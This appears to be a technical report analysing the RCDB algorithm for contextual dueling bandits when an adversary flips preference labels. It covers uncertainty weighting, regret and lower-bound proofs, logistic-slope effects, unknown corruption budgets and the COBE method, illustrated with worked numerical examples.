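Let φ_i be the difference between the feature vectors of the two options that the learner compared in round i, and let w_i be the weight of that comparison. At the start of round t, the learner computes the matrix

Σ_t = λI + κ ∑ w_i φ_i φ_iᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive number (1/B² in the proof), and the sum ∑ runs over all earlier rounds. The matrix records how much evidence the learner has in each direction of the feature space. From it, the learner can calculate its uncertainty about any pair with feature difference φ:

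‖φ‖ = √(φᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ φ).

The uncertainty is large for a pair unlike any the learner has compared before. If the learner compares the same pair n times at full weight, the uncertainty falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Next comes the estimate θ_t, which is the solution of

λθ + ∑ w_i [σ(⟨φ_i, θ⟩) − o_i] φ_i = 0.

Here ⟨φ_i, θ⟩ is the reward difference that θ predicts for the pair, and o_i is the observed label, which is 1 if the first option won and 0 if it lost. The bracket is the predicted probability that the first option wins minus the observed label. The equation makes the weighted prediction errors cancel out, except that λθ pulls θ slightly towards zero. If all weights are one and the link function is logistic, this is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters.

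A prompt or other context then arrives, and the learner chooses the pair (a, b) with the highest value of

r̂(a) + r̂(b) + β‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖,

where r̂ is the reward according to θ_t, φ(a) is the feature vector of option a, and β is the confidence radius. The first two terms favour good options. The third is a bonus for pairs whose comparison would teach the learner a lot. Pairing an option with itself earns no bonus, so the learner does this only once the best option's estimated lead over each rival exceeds the bonus for comparing them.

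The person gives a true label for the chosen pair, and the adversary may flip it. After recording the result, the learner assigns the weight

w_t = min(1, χ/‖φ_t‖),

where χ is the clipping threshold. A comparison has full weight if its uncertainty is at most χ. Otherwise, the weight is just low enough to make w_t‖φ_t‖ equal to χ. This product measures how much influence the label can have on the estimate, and it never exceeds χ.

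Suppose there are two features, accuracy and brevity, and the learner has much more evidence about accuracy. The matrix Σ_t is diagonal, with entries of 100 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, and χ is 0.1. If two answers differ by 0.5 in accuracy alone, the uncertainty is 0.05 and the comparison has full weight. If they differ by 0.5 in brevity alone, the uncertainty is 0.5 and the weight is 0.2. Without weighting, a false label about brevity could have ten times as much influence as one about accuracy; weighting reduces this to twice as much (own calculation).

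A comparison's weight depends only on the chosen pair and on the earlier pairs and their weights, not on the label or who gave it, so the learner could compute it before asking the question. A low weight therefore means that a false label would be especially harmful, not that the label is more likely to be false. Di and colleagues, however, describe the weights as scepticism towards feedback that may be untrustworthy.

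The weighting also reduces the influence of honest labels. In the example, about five comparisons on brevity provide as much evidence as one at full weight. The weights rise as evidence accumulates and uncertainty falls, but this can take a long time when the budget is large. With the value of χ from the proof, a learner that kept comparing a single pair would need about 2C²/d comparisons before new ones received full weight, which is 200,000 for d = 10 and C = 1,000 (own calculation).

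### Why the confidence radius stops growing with C

The first part of the proof bounds the distance between the estimate θ_t and the true parameter θ*. Each observed label differs from its true winning probability for up to two reasons. One is the ordinary randomness of human choice, ε_i, which is the true label minus its probability. The other is the flip, f_i, which is +1 or −1 if the adversary reversed the label and 0 if it did not. Substituting both into the equation for the estimate gives

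λθ_t + ∑ w_i [σ(⟨φ_i, θ_t⟩) − σ(⟨φ_i, θ*⟩)] φ_i = ∑ w_i ε_i φ_i + ∑ w_i f_i φ_i.

The bracket on the left compares the predicted winning probability with the true one. Because the link function has a slope of at least κ, an error in the estimated reward difference produces an error at least κ times as large in the probability. The left side can therefore be small only if θ_t is close to θ*. Measuring the distance between them with the matrix Σ_t, so that errors in well-tested directions count more, Di and colleagues obtain

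distance ≤ √λ·B + ‖∑ w_i ε_i φ_i‖ + ‖∑ w_i f_i φ_i‖.

The first term comes from the pull towards zero. The second comes from randomness in the true labels and would be there without any adversary. With probability at least 1 − δ, it stays below √(d log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ) in every round. A strong adversary can't make it larger by exploiting what it sees, because it acts only after the true label is drawn, and the pair and its weight don't depend on that draw. The errors ε_i therefore still average out to zero.

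The third term contains all the manipulation. It is a sum with one entry for each flipped label, and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Each entry had length w_i‖φ_i‖, at most χ, when the learner recorded it, and later comparisons can only reduce that length because more evidence means less uncertainty. So C flips contribute at most χC. This bound covers every strategy within the budget because it doesn't depend on which labels the adversary flips or why.

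The learner can thus set its confidence radius to

β = √λ·B + √(d log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ) + χC.

Choosing χ = √d/(C√κ) makes the last term √(d/κ) for any budget C, which is no larger than the allowance for randomness in honest feedback. For d = 10 and B = 1, the last term is about 9.8 whether the budget is 10 flips or 10,000. The allowance for randomness is about 43 in a run of a million rounds with δ = 1% (own calculation).

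The budget now appears in the threshold instead of the radius. As C rises from 10 to 10,000 in this example, χ falls from about 0.98 to about 0.00098, so the learner reduces the weight of many more comparisons.

### From the radius to the regret

The second part of the proof connects the radius to the reward lost. Let a and b be the options that the learner chose in round t, and a* the best one available. The learner could have paired a* with a, or a* with b, but neither pair had a higher value than (a, b) under its selection rule. Therefore

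r̂(a*) + r̂(a) + β‖φ(a*) − φ(a)‖ ≤ r̂(a) + r̂(b) + β‖φ_t‖,

r̂(a*) + r̂(b) + β‖φ(a*) − φ(b)‖ ≤ r̂(a) + r̂(b) + β‖φ_t‖.

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

[r̂(a*) − r̂(a) + β‖φ(a*) − φ(a)‖] + [r̂(a*) − r̂(b) + β‖φ(a*) − φ(b)‖] ≤ 2β‖φ_t‖.

If the true parameter lies in the confidence set, each bracket is at least the true reward gap between a* and the chosen option. The round's regret is the sum of these two gaps, so it is at most 2β‖φ_t‖. Regret can therefore be large only when the learner is very uncertain about the pair, which is also when it has the most to learn.

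The total regret is then at most 2β times the sum of the uncertainties over all rounds. The elliptical potential lemma, a standard result, bounds a closely related sum. The sum of κ·w_t‖φ_t‖² over all rounds, with each term capped at 1, is at most of order d log T. For example, if a single pair is compared repeatedly at full weight, the nth comparison contributes about 1/n, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically. With d directions to learn about, the bound is about d times as large.

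Di and colleagues split the rounds into two groups, because the lemma bounds squared uncertainties while the regret depends on the uncertainties themselves. The calculation below omits logarithms.

In rounds with full weight, the squared uncertainties add up to at most d/κ. There are at most T such rounds, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the uncertainties themselves add up to at most √(T·d/κ). Multiplying by the radius, which is of order √(d/κ), gives

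√(d/κ) × √(dT/κ) = d√T/κ.

In rounds with reduced weight, w_t‖φ_t‖ equals χ exactly. The uncertainty ‖φ_t‖ is therefore the same as w_t‖φ_t‖²/χ, and the lemma applies directly, without the Cauchy–Schwarz step that brings in √T. The uncertainties add up to at most d/(κχ), and multiplying by the radius gives

√(d/κ) × d/(κχ) = √(d/κ) × d·C√κ/(κ√d) = dC/κ.

The regret is d√T/κ + dC/κ, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors for general link functions. A variant for the logistic function improves the first term.

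### An unweighted learner that knows C

The older methods that widen the radius by C are a weak baseline because they overestimate how much flips can damage an unweighted estimate. A fairer baseline is an unweighted method that is given C and widens the radius only as much as necessary.

Consider a learner that compares one pair N times at full weight, while the adversary flips C of the labels. The flips contribute C‖φ‖ to the error, and the uncertainty ‖φ‖ is at most 1/√(κN). Since the adversary can't flip more labels than there are, N is at least C, and the contribution is at most √(C/κ). The same limit holds when the flips are spread over different pairs. The rival's radius is therefore of order √(d/κ) + √(C/κ). All its comparisons have full weight, so its uncertainties add up to √(dT/κ), and its regret is of order

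(d√T + √(dCT))/κ.

This derivation and the figures below are this report's own calculations. They treat κ as a constant, omit logarithms and set all other constants to one. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the three approaches compare as follows.

| Flip budget C | Unweighted, radius widened by C | Unweighted, radius widened by √C | RCDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 326,000 | 42,000 | 11,000 |
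| 1,000 | 3,170,000 | 110,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 31,600,000 | 326,000 | 110,000 |

With 1,000 flips, the fair rival's bound is about 110,000 and RCDB's is about 20,000. RCDB's bound is at most twice its value without flips as long as C is at most √T, which is 1,000 here. The rival's bound doubles at C = d, which is ten flips.

The rival does worse because it must keep a wide radius for the whole run. Flips do the most damage when the learner has little other evidence, and their effect fades as honest labels accumulate. If the adversary uses all 1,000 flips on the first 1,000 comparisons of a pair, their effect on the estimate after 100,000 comparisons is a tenth of its peak (own calculation). But the rival has no information about when the flips happened, so its radius must still cover the peak effect, and it explores too much in every round. RCDB prevents that peak and loses extra reward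 only in the rounds with reduced weight.

For numerical rewards, He and colleagues list a smaller bound than the fair rival's, for Robust OFUL, an algorithm by Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022). When every corruption has size one, the Robust OFUL bound becomes d√T + √(CT), or about 42,000 in the example with 1,000 flips. This is still twice RCDB's figure, and Wei, Dann and Zimmert assume a weak adversary.

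RCDB compares less favourably once the constants and logarithms are put back. In the example with 1,000 flips, with B = 1 and δ = 1%, the formula in the proof gives RCDB a bound of about 38 million, while the same steps give the unweighted rival about 21 million. Neither bound is informative, since the worst possible choices in every round would lose only 4 million. RCDB's corruption term contains more logarithmic factors than the rival's, and a million rounds are too few to make up for them. Over 100 million rounds with the same 1,000 flips, RCDB's bound is about 143 million and the rival's about 249 million, out of a possible 400 million (own calculations). The proof therefore establishes an advantage in how regret grows over very long runs, but experiments are needed to judge whether weighting is better in a run of ordinary length.

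### Experiments

Di and colleagues tested RCDB in a simulation. Each option was a vector of five features, each equal to 1/√5 or −1/√5, and all 32 such vectors were available in every round. They drew the true parameter at random, scaled it to length 2, and generated labels with the logistic function. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds, and they averaged the regret over ten runs. In the main comparison, the adversary could flip 45 labels (about the square root of the number of rounds), which is roughly 2% of the total.

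The experiments simulated four kinds of adversarial feedback. Two ignore the learner's choices and place the false labels either all at the start of the run or at random times. The other two use knowledge of the chosen pair and the true preferences. One reverses only labels that favour the truly better option, and the other promotes a single inferior option.

There were three rival algorithms, all of which estimate the parameter without weights:

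- MaxInP (Saha, 2021) keeps a set of options that might still be the best, and compares the two whose difference is most uncertain.
- CoLSTIM (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) pairs the option with the highest estimated reward with its toughest competitor, adding a bonus for uncertainty.
- MaxPairUCB (2023) chooses pairs by the same rule as RCDB.

RCDB had the lowest regret when the false labels came at the start or at random, with CoLSTIM second. The adversary who reversed only correct labels did much more damage, raising the other algorithms' regret while RCDB's stayed low. Some honest labels are wrong by chance, and this adversary leaves those alone, so every label the learner receives favours the worse option until the adversary's budget runs out. CoLSTIM did worst against the adversary who promoted one inferior option.

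In a second test, Di and colleagues raised the budget C from 20 to 200 flipped labels in steps of 20, with all the flips at the start. Regret grew roughly in proportion to C, as the theory predicts, and RCDB's was again the lowest.

The most informative comparison is with MaxPairUCB, which chooses pairs in the same way as RCDB, so the difference in regret is due mainly to the weights. The tuning favoured the rivals in one respect, because Di and colleagues adjusted the rivals' parameters separately for each kind of attack, while RCDB's depended only on C. But RCDB received the exact budget, and none of the rivals has a margin designed for it. The experiments therefore don't include the fair rival described above, an unweighted learner that widens its radius by √C. They also don't measure how much RCDB loses on clean labels, since the smallest budget was 20.

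The guarantee explains little of RCDB's result at this scale. For a parameter of length 2, κ is about 0.018, and the terms d√T/κ and dC/κ add up to about 25,000 even without constants and logarithms. Choosing the worst option twice in every round would lose at most 16,000 (own calculation). RCDB did far better than its proof guarantees for such a short run. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes only from tests against four simulated adversaries.

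### What the guarantee assumes

RCDB needs a known feature map in which the true reward is linear. This holds by construction in the simulation, but it will hold only approximately for real preferences, and the approximation error acts like corruption in every round. He et al. analyze this effect for numerical rewards. If the linear model is wrong by up to 0.01 in each round, the total error over a million rounds is equivalent to a corruption budget of 10,000. With d = 10, the corresponding regret term is 100,000, or 0.1 per round (own calculation). He et al. note that algorithms designed for this kind of error can reduce the term by a factor of √d.

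Di and colleagues note that their method does not cover nonlinear rewards, and they leave this to future work. Parts of a nonlinear method already exist. Ye and colleagues (2023) extended uncertainty weights to nonlinear models for numerical rewards, and Verma and colleagues (2024) used neural networks to model rewards in dueling bandits.

The learner also needs the flip budget C, because the threshold χ and the radius β depend on it. If C is unknown, the designer has to assume a tolerance threshold C̄, and the guarantee holds only if the true number of flips is at most C̄. The formulas also contain κ and B, so the designer needs a bound on the size of the true parameter. Increasing B from 1 to 2 raises the regret bound about sixfold, because κ shrinks by that factor (own calculation).

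The proof also requires the link function to have a slope of at least κ at both the estimated and the true reward differences. The slope of the logistic function can fall below κ if the estimate θ_t is longer than B. The term λθ in RCDB's equation discourages long estimates but does not rule them out, so a designer who uses the logistic function would have to keep the estimate within the radius B in a separate step.

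The estimate is manageable to compute for small problems. Finding it is a convex problem, which standard methods solve reliably, but the equation involves every past comparison. Evaluating it even once per round over a million rounds means processing about 5 × 10^11 comparisons (own calculation). The weighted least squares method of He and colleagues avoids this by summarising past data in running totals.

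Choosing the pair is harder. The regret proof relies on the learner finding the pair with the highest value exactly, since it compares the chosen pair with the pairs that contain the best option. With 32 options there are 528 pairs to check, including each option paired with itself. With 1,000 options there are about 500,000, and an exhaustive search over all possible responses of a language model is impossible. Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, similarly object that earlier algorithms for the general problem of contextual duels typically rely on optimisation steps that are computationally infeasible for complex classes of functions.

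A designer could instead have the model generate 20 candidate responses to each prompt and search the 210 pairs among them. RCDB's guarantee would still apply, but only relative to the best of the 20 candidates. If the model rarely generates a good response, the regret could be low even though the answers are poor.

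## Lower bounds and the cost of near-certain preferences

No algorithm can achieve regret of a lower order than RCDB's across all link functions. Di and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any d, C and κ, there is a problem whose link function has slope at least κ and on which the algorithm's regret is at least a constant times (d√T + dC)/κ. The bound holds when the number of rounds T is at least 4d²/25 and at least dC.

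The proof constructs two problems, one with honest labels and one with flipped labels, and each gives one of the two terms in the bound. The larger term is at least half their sum, so the harder problem gives the full bound up to a factor of two.

### Learning d signs from honest labels

In the first problem, the link function is linear with slope 1, so a reward difference of x gives a winning probability of ½ + x. The options are all the vectors of length at most 1. Each of the d weights is either +Δ or −Δ, so the learner only has to find their signs. The best option points in the direction of the weight vector and has reward Δ√d.

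Di and colleagues set Δ = √(d/T)/20, which is small enough that the learner cannot determine all the signs from T labels. The squared coordinates of an option of length 1 sum to 1, so a typical one is 1/d. The evidence about one sign over T rounds is therefore of order Δ²T/d, which for this Δ is a small constant for any T. Testing one coordinate at a time doesn't help, because each would then get only T/d rounds. The learner therefore gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong, and each wrong sign adds about Δ/√d to the loss per round. Over d signs and T rounds, the loss is of order Δ√d·T, or d√T.

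The full proof gives a regret of at least d√T/40. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 this is 250, a quarter of the regret of a learner that ignores every label and always plays the zero vector (own calculation).

### Why each flip costs d times as much

The second problem has only d options, one for each coordinate. One option has reward 1/4 and the others have reward 0. The good option wins 75% of its comparisons with the others, and a comparison between two of the others is a coin toss. The adversary knows which option is good. The first C times the learner compares the good option with another, the adversary replaces the label with a coin toss, so it flips at most C labels.

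Until the adversary stops, every duel looks like a coin toss. In the first dC/4 rounds the learner makes dC/2 picks, two per duel, so at most half of the d options can have been picked C times. If the good option has been picked fewer than C times, the learner has no evidence about it yet. With d = 10 and C = 1,000, this stage lasts 2,500 rounds and includes 5,000 picks. In that case, fewer than 1,000 picks are of the good option and each other pick adds 1/4 to the regret, so the regret is at least 1,000 (own calculation).

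The factor d appears because the learner has to check every option, while the adversary uses its budget on only one. This requires a strong adversary, which can wait until the learner picks that option.

Bogunovic and colleagues devised this argument for numerical rewards, and Di and colleagues adapted it to duels. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) proves a counterpart for systems that act over H steps per episode, where the adversary corrupts the transitions between states. The lower bound is of order HdC. C caps the corruption at each step separately, so the total can reach HC, and each unit again adds regret on the order of d.

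Both dueling problems use a link function with slope 1. To introduce κ, Di and colleagues flatten the link function to slope κ and multiply all rewards by 1/κ. Every label keeps the same probability, so the learner behaves exactly as before, but each mistake loses 1/κ times as much reward.

This step makes the feature vectors longer than 1, which RCDB's guarantee doesn't allow, but the conclusion holds without this step. In the first problem, the weights are so small in a long run that one can enlarge them instead of the feature vectors. In the second, the good option can have an advantage of B, which the adversary hides by flipping only a share κB of that option's comparisons. C flips then last for about C/(κB) comparisons of the good option. The learner has to try all d options that often and loses B each time, so the total loss is again of order dC/κ (own calculation).

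### Finite sets of options

Some papers give the unavoidable regret on honest labels as √(dT) instead of d√T because they consider a different set of options. In the first problem above, the learner chooses from a continuous set and can get each of the d signs wrong independently. If there are only d options, one per coordinate, the learner can try each for T/d rounds, which is enough to detect gaps larger than about √(d/T). Choosing an option that is worse by that amount in all T rounds gives a total regret of about √(dT).

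The two rates match when the number of options K is as large as 2^d. Di and Gu's rate for numerical rewards contains √(dT log K), and log K is then about 0.7d, so this term is again on the order of d√T.

*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) derives the √(dT) lower bound from an older one for numerical rewards. Adding independent Gumbel noise to two rewards and reporting only which total is larger produces labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. A dueling algorithm with lower regret would therefore violate the older bound. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, prove a lower bound of the same order even when regret counts only the better of the two options in each duel.

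For flipped labels and finitely many options, *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) gives a lower bound of √(dT) + dC, plus a term for late labels. The corruption term is the same as before because the hard problem behind it has only d options. RCDB's clean term is √d times as large as √(dT), or 10,000 compared with about 3,200 for d = 10 and a million rounds (own calculation, ignoring κ).

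### When the better answer almost always wins

The lower bound uses a link function that is equally flat everywhere. The logistic function is that flat only when one option is much better than the other, so the general bound may be too pessimistic for logistic preferences.

As B rises from 1 to 5, the logistic function's κ falls from about 0.105 to 0.000045. At B = 5, the best possible answer beats the worst 99.995% of the time (own calculations). *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) notes that such one-sided comparisons are common with language models, and that existing guarantees for online RLHF grew exponentially with the scale of the rewards. Since κ is the smallest slope over all possible pairs, one near-certain pair makes it tiny, even if the learner never compares that pair.

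Suppose d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and all labels are honest. Ignoring constants and logarithms, RCDB's bound d√T/κ is about 95,000 at B = 1, compared with a loss of 4 million from the worst possible choices. At B = 5 the bound is 220 million, but the worst possible choices would lose only 20 million, so the bound is uninformative. It would take about 121 million rounds for the bound to fall below the largest possible loss. Each flipped label would add another 220,000 to the bound at B = 5, so over a million rounds the corruption term alone would exceed 20 million after 91 flips (own calculations).

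Other researchers have reduced this dependence. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a regret bound of order √(d³T/κ), so at B = 5 the slope contributes a factor of about 148 instead of 22,028 (own calculation). For the logistic bandit, in which the learner picks one option and receives a yes-or-no answer, Faury and colleagues removed the dependence in 2020, as *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

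### RCDB-S: estimating the slope of each comparison

Di and colleagues use a similar idea in RCDB-S, a variant of RCDB for the logistic function. Good options have similar rewards, so once the learner mostly compares good options with each other, the reward differences are close to zero, where the logistic function's slope is about 0.25. RCDB instead treats every comparison as if the slope were κ.

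RCDB-S keeps RCDB's matrix Σ_t, its estimate θ_t and a confidence radius β_t. After choosing a pair with feature difference φ_t, it calculates an upper limit on the true reward difference:

D_t = |⟨φ_t, θ_t⟩| + β_t‖φ_t‖.

The first part is the estimated difference, and the second is the margin that the confidence set requires. The slope σ′ of the logistic function decreases with distance from zero, so the true slope for this pair is at least

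v_t = max(κ, σ′(D_t)),

provided the true parameter lies in the confidence set. RCDB-S then uses these slopes in a second matrix,

Λ_t = λI + ∑ w_i v_i φ_i φ_iᵀ.

It chooses the next pair by RCDB's rule, but measures uncertainty with Λ_t and uses a different radius. The weights w_i still depend on Σ_t.

For example, let B = 5, and suppose a pair has an estimated difference of 0.5 and a margin of 1.5. Then D_t is 2 and the slope is at least 0.105, about 2,300 times κ. If more evidence reduces the margin to 0.1, the guaranteed slope rises to 0.229 (own calculation). The learner counts information that RCDB leaves out, so it explores less.

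The proof is difficult because some comparisons still have a small v_t. The uncertainties in full-weight rounds add up to at most about √(d·∑ 1/v_t), ignoring logarithmic factors. If v_t were always κ, the sum ∑ 1/v_t would be T/κ, as in RCDB's analysis. Di and colleagues show that the sum is at most 4T plus lower-order terms in T.

v_t can be small because the learner is very uncertain about the pair, which happens less often as evidence accumulates, or because the two options have very different true rewards. In the second case, at least one option is far below the best, so the round adds to the regret. The true reward differences of all chosen pairs therefore add up to at most the total regret R. This puts R on both sides of the inequality, in the form R ≤ a√R + b, which implies R ≤ a² + 2b.

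The new radius is of order B^1.5·√d, and the final regret is of order

d·B^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ).

The factor 1/κ has disappeared from the first term. At B = 5, the factor B^1.5 that replaces it is only about 11.

### When the improvement takes effect

The last term doesn't grow with T, but it contains 1/κ². It comes from a warm-up period in which the learner compares options far from the best, where slopes may be close to κ. The table shows the term's size for d = 10 and a million honest labels (own calculations, ignoring constants and logarithms).

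| B | RCDB | RCDB-S, term with √T | RCDB-S, fixed term | Rounds until RCDB-S has the smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 566,000 | 28,000 | 1.3 million | 6 million |
| 3 | 4.1 million | 52,000 | 149 million | 1.4 billion |
| 5 | 220 million | 112,000 | 1.2 trillion | 30 trillion |

At B = 1, RCDB-S reduces the bound from 95,000 to about 20,000. At B = 5, where the improvement matters most, the fixed term is about 60,000 times the largest possible loss over a million rounds, so no realistic number of human comparisons would make the new bound better.

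The comparison at B = 1 also depends on leaving out the constants. With the constants and logarithms from the proofs included, and a 1% chance of failure, RCDB-S has a larger bound than RCDB at B = 1 for a run of any length (own calculation). RCDB-S may still do better than RCDB in practice, but Di and colleagues' experiments include only RCDB.

### Flips where the link is flat

The corruption term of RCDB-S still contains 1/κ. Di and colleagues explain that a strong adversary can save its flips for rounds in which the link function is nearly flat.

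A false label does far more damage when one option is almost certain to be preferred than when the two are equally good. Suppose B = 5, so that rewards can differ by at most 10, and the learner has compared two options with that maximum difference a thousand times. With honest labels, the better option will almost certainly have won every time. A single flip changes the record to 999 to 1, and the best-fitting reward difference falls from 10 to 6.9. If the options were equally good, one flip in a record of 500 to 500 would move the estimate by only 0.004 (own calculation). The error also affects the learner's reward estimates for other options.

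RCDB-S limits this damage with the same kind of weights as RCDB. These weights depend on Σ_t, which is computed as if the slope were κ in every round, so the number of rounds with reduced weight can still grow with 1/κ. The resulting term, dBC/κ, is B times as large as the corresponding term for RCDB. At B = 5, RCDB has the smaller bound whenever C exceeds about √T/4, for any T (own calculation).

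It is an open question whether every algorithm has to lose this much under the logistic function. The lower bound doesn't settle this because it uses a link function whose slope is κ even at zero. The adversary needs many flips to disguise a near-certain preference. At B = 5, it has to flip half of a pair's labels to hide a reward difference of 10. The learner then loses about 20 units of reward per flip on that pair, far less than the 22,028 one would expect from 1/κ (own calculation).

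*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) leaves a similar gap in a related problem, where the learner picks one option and sees an outcome whose average depends on a linear score through a link function. The leading term of the regret bound also depends on the local slope. For corruption, Kim, Lee and Yun prove an upper bound of order dC/κ and a lower bound of order dC. These rates don't transfer directly to duels because they measure regret in average outcomes instead of underlying rewards.

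Their fixed term, however, grows only with d²/κ. For d = 10 and the value of κ at B = 5, it is about 2.2 million instead of 1.2 trillion (own calculation, ignoring constants). A better analysis might therefore remove the 1/κ² from the bound for RCDB-S.

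## Unknown budgets and the cost on clean data

A designer rarely knows how many labels an adversary will reverse. Di and colleagues therefore follow He and colleagues and run RCDB with a tolerance threshold C̄, the number of flips that the designer wants to withstand, in place of C. If the true number of flips is at most C̄, the regret is of order

(d√T + dC̄)/κ.

The bound depends on the threshold C̄ rather than the actual number of flipped labels C, so the full threshold counts toward the bound even when no labels are flipped. If more than C̄ labels are false, the only remaining bound is proportional to T. Any algorithm satisfies such a bound when rewards are bounded, so it is effectively no guarantee. However, RCDB won't necessarily fail as soon as the number of false labels exceeds C̄.

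### How much tolerance is free

As with a known budget, setting the threshold to C̄ = √T only doubles the bound. A designer can therefore tolerate about 316 flips in 100,000 labels (0.3%) or 1,000 in a million (0.1%) while the bound still grows like √T.

The tolerated share of false labels shrinks as the run gets longer. If 1% of labels are false throughout, their number exceeds √T after 10,000 labels. If each annotator supplies 1,000 labels, the √T threshold allows one annotator out of 1,000 to falsify every answer in a run of a million labels, but only ten out of 100,000 in a run of 100 million (own calculations).

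Setting C̄ = √T is "free" only in terms of the growth rate, and the learner can still be noticeably slower on clean data. With the value of χ from the proof, RCDB needs about 2C̄²/d comparisons in one direction of the feature space before it gives new ones full weight. If it had to explore all d directions equally, it would need 2C̄² = 2T comparisons, twice the length of the run (own calculation).

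The √T threshold raises the regret bound on easy problems too. For numerical rewards, He and colleagues also prove a regret bound of order d²/Δ + dC, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.2, the first term is 500. In a run of a million rounds, C̄ = √T = 1,000, which adds 10,000. The added term is no larger than the first only if C̄ is at most about d/Δ = 50, however long the run (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms).

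### Why fast learners are easy to mislead

Without knowing the true budget, an ideal algorithm would have the usual regret on clean feedback and regret that rises gradually with that budget. He et al. prove that this is impossible against a strong adversary, extending an argument that Bogunovic et al. made for two dimensions.

The proof applies to any learner whose average regret on clean feedback is at most R. It considers two problems with numerical rewards, d options and no noise. In the first, nobody corrupts the feedback. Option 1 has reward 1/4 and all others have reward 1/8, so each try of an inferior option adds 1/8 to the regret. The learner therefore tries inferior options at most 8R times on average. Since there are d − 1 of them, the learner tries at least one, say option 2, at most 8R/(d − 1) times on average. By Markov's inequality, it tries option 2 fewer than 16R/(d − 1) times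 in at least half of all runs.

In the second problem, option 2 is best, with a reward of 3/8. Whenever the learner tries it, the adversary lowers the observed reward to 1/8, which uses 1/4 unit of its budget. The learner then sees exactly what it would see in the first problem, so it makes the same choices. In at least half of all runs, a budget of 4R/(d − 1) is enough to disguise every try of option 2. In those runs, the learner never discovers that the option is good, and it loses at least 1/8 in almost every round.

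Suppose d = 10, T is 100 million, and the learner achieves a clean regret of d√T = 100,000. The adversary then needs a corruption budget C of about 44,000, or 0.04% of T, to cause an average regret of at least 6.2 million. For a learner that knows C, the bound d√T + dC is about 544,000, ignoring constants and logarithms (own calculations).

The adversary has to see the learner's choice so that it uses none of its budget in rounds when the learner ignores option 2, which a good learner does most of the time. A weak adversary, which can't see the choice, would have to commit 1/4 of a unit in every round, or 25 million units in the example.

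Di and colleagues rely on this result for comparisons, and the argument does carry over. With the linear link function from the lower bounds above, let option 1 have reward 1/8, the disguised option 1/4, and the others 0. To make the disguised option look like those with reward 0, the adversary has to flip an average of one in four of its duels, from a win to a loss. The expected number of flips is therefore again at most 4R/(d − 1) in the runs where the learner rarely picks the disguised option (own calculation).

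A designer can still choose how much regret on clean data to accept in exchange for tolerating more corruption. A learner with clean regret R fails on some problem once the budget is a constant multiple of R/d. The algorithm of He and colleagues with C̄ = R/d tolerates budgets up to R/d, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The table shows the options for numerical rewards with d = 10 and a million rounds (own calculations, with the constants in the regret bound set to one).

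| Threshold C̄ | Share of rounds | Bound on clean regret | Budget that misleads a learner with this clean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10,000 | 4,400 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 11,000 | 4,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20,000 | 8,900 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 110,000 | 49,000 |

The result rules out sublinear regret at budgets well above √T only for algorithms with near-optimal regret on clean feedback. A threshold of T^(3/4) gives regret of order d·T^(3/4) for any budget up to T^(3/4), so the average loss per round still falls to zero. But this higher bound also applies to clean feedback.

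The tolerance threshold improves on earlier bounds for budgets up to √T. For a strong adversary and an unknown budget, *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) lists an earlier bound of order d√T + d^1.5·C + C². The last term reaches T when C is √T, so this bound is also linear in T at that budget. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) described the C² term as unavoidable against such an adversary, but the tolerance threshold avoids it for budgets up to √T. With C = 500, d = 10 and a million rounds, the older bound is about 276,000 and the bound with C̄ = √T is 20,000 (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms).

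### Testing several guesses against a weak adversary

Against a weak adversary, the learner can find a suitable threshold by trial and error. Wei and colleagues do this with COBE ("COrruption-robustness through Balancing and Elimination"), which turns an algorithm for a known budget into one for an unknown budget. COBE is designed for numerical rewards.

COBE runs several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess of the budget. The smallest guess is about √T, since smaller budgets don't change the growth rate, and each later guess is double the one before. For a million rounds, the guesses are 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on. In each round, COBE picks one copy at random, choosing the first about half the time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on.

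This is the sampling idea from the parallel layers of Lykouris and colleagues. If the total corruption is at most 4,096 units, the third copy receives about an eighth of it, or 512 units, so it only needs protection against that amount plus a margin for chance. Copies with larger guesses run proportionally less often, so all the copies have about the same tolerance, and the cautious ones reduce performance only slightly when the feedback is clean.

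COBE then compares the total reward each copy has earned, after dividing it by the share of rounds in which that copy runs to put the totals on the same scale. If a copy with a small guess has fallen behind one with a larger guess by more than its regret bound and chance could account for, the smallest guess must be too low. COBE drops that guess and restarts with the others. A guess that is too low but passes the test can stay, because its copy is earning nearly as much reward as the copies with larger guesses.

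He and colleagues point out that combining COBE with their weighting algorithm gives regret of order d√T + dC∞, the same as if the learner knew C∞. Wei and colleagues also developed a variant of COBE that keeps the low regret of easy problems. It requires a single best policy and the same options in every round, and its regret scales as the smaller of 1/Δ and √T, plus the corruption. A learner facing a weak adversary therefore need not incur extra regret to guard against a stronger one.

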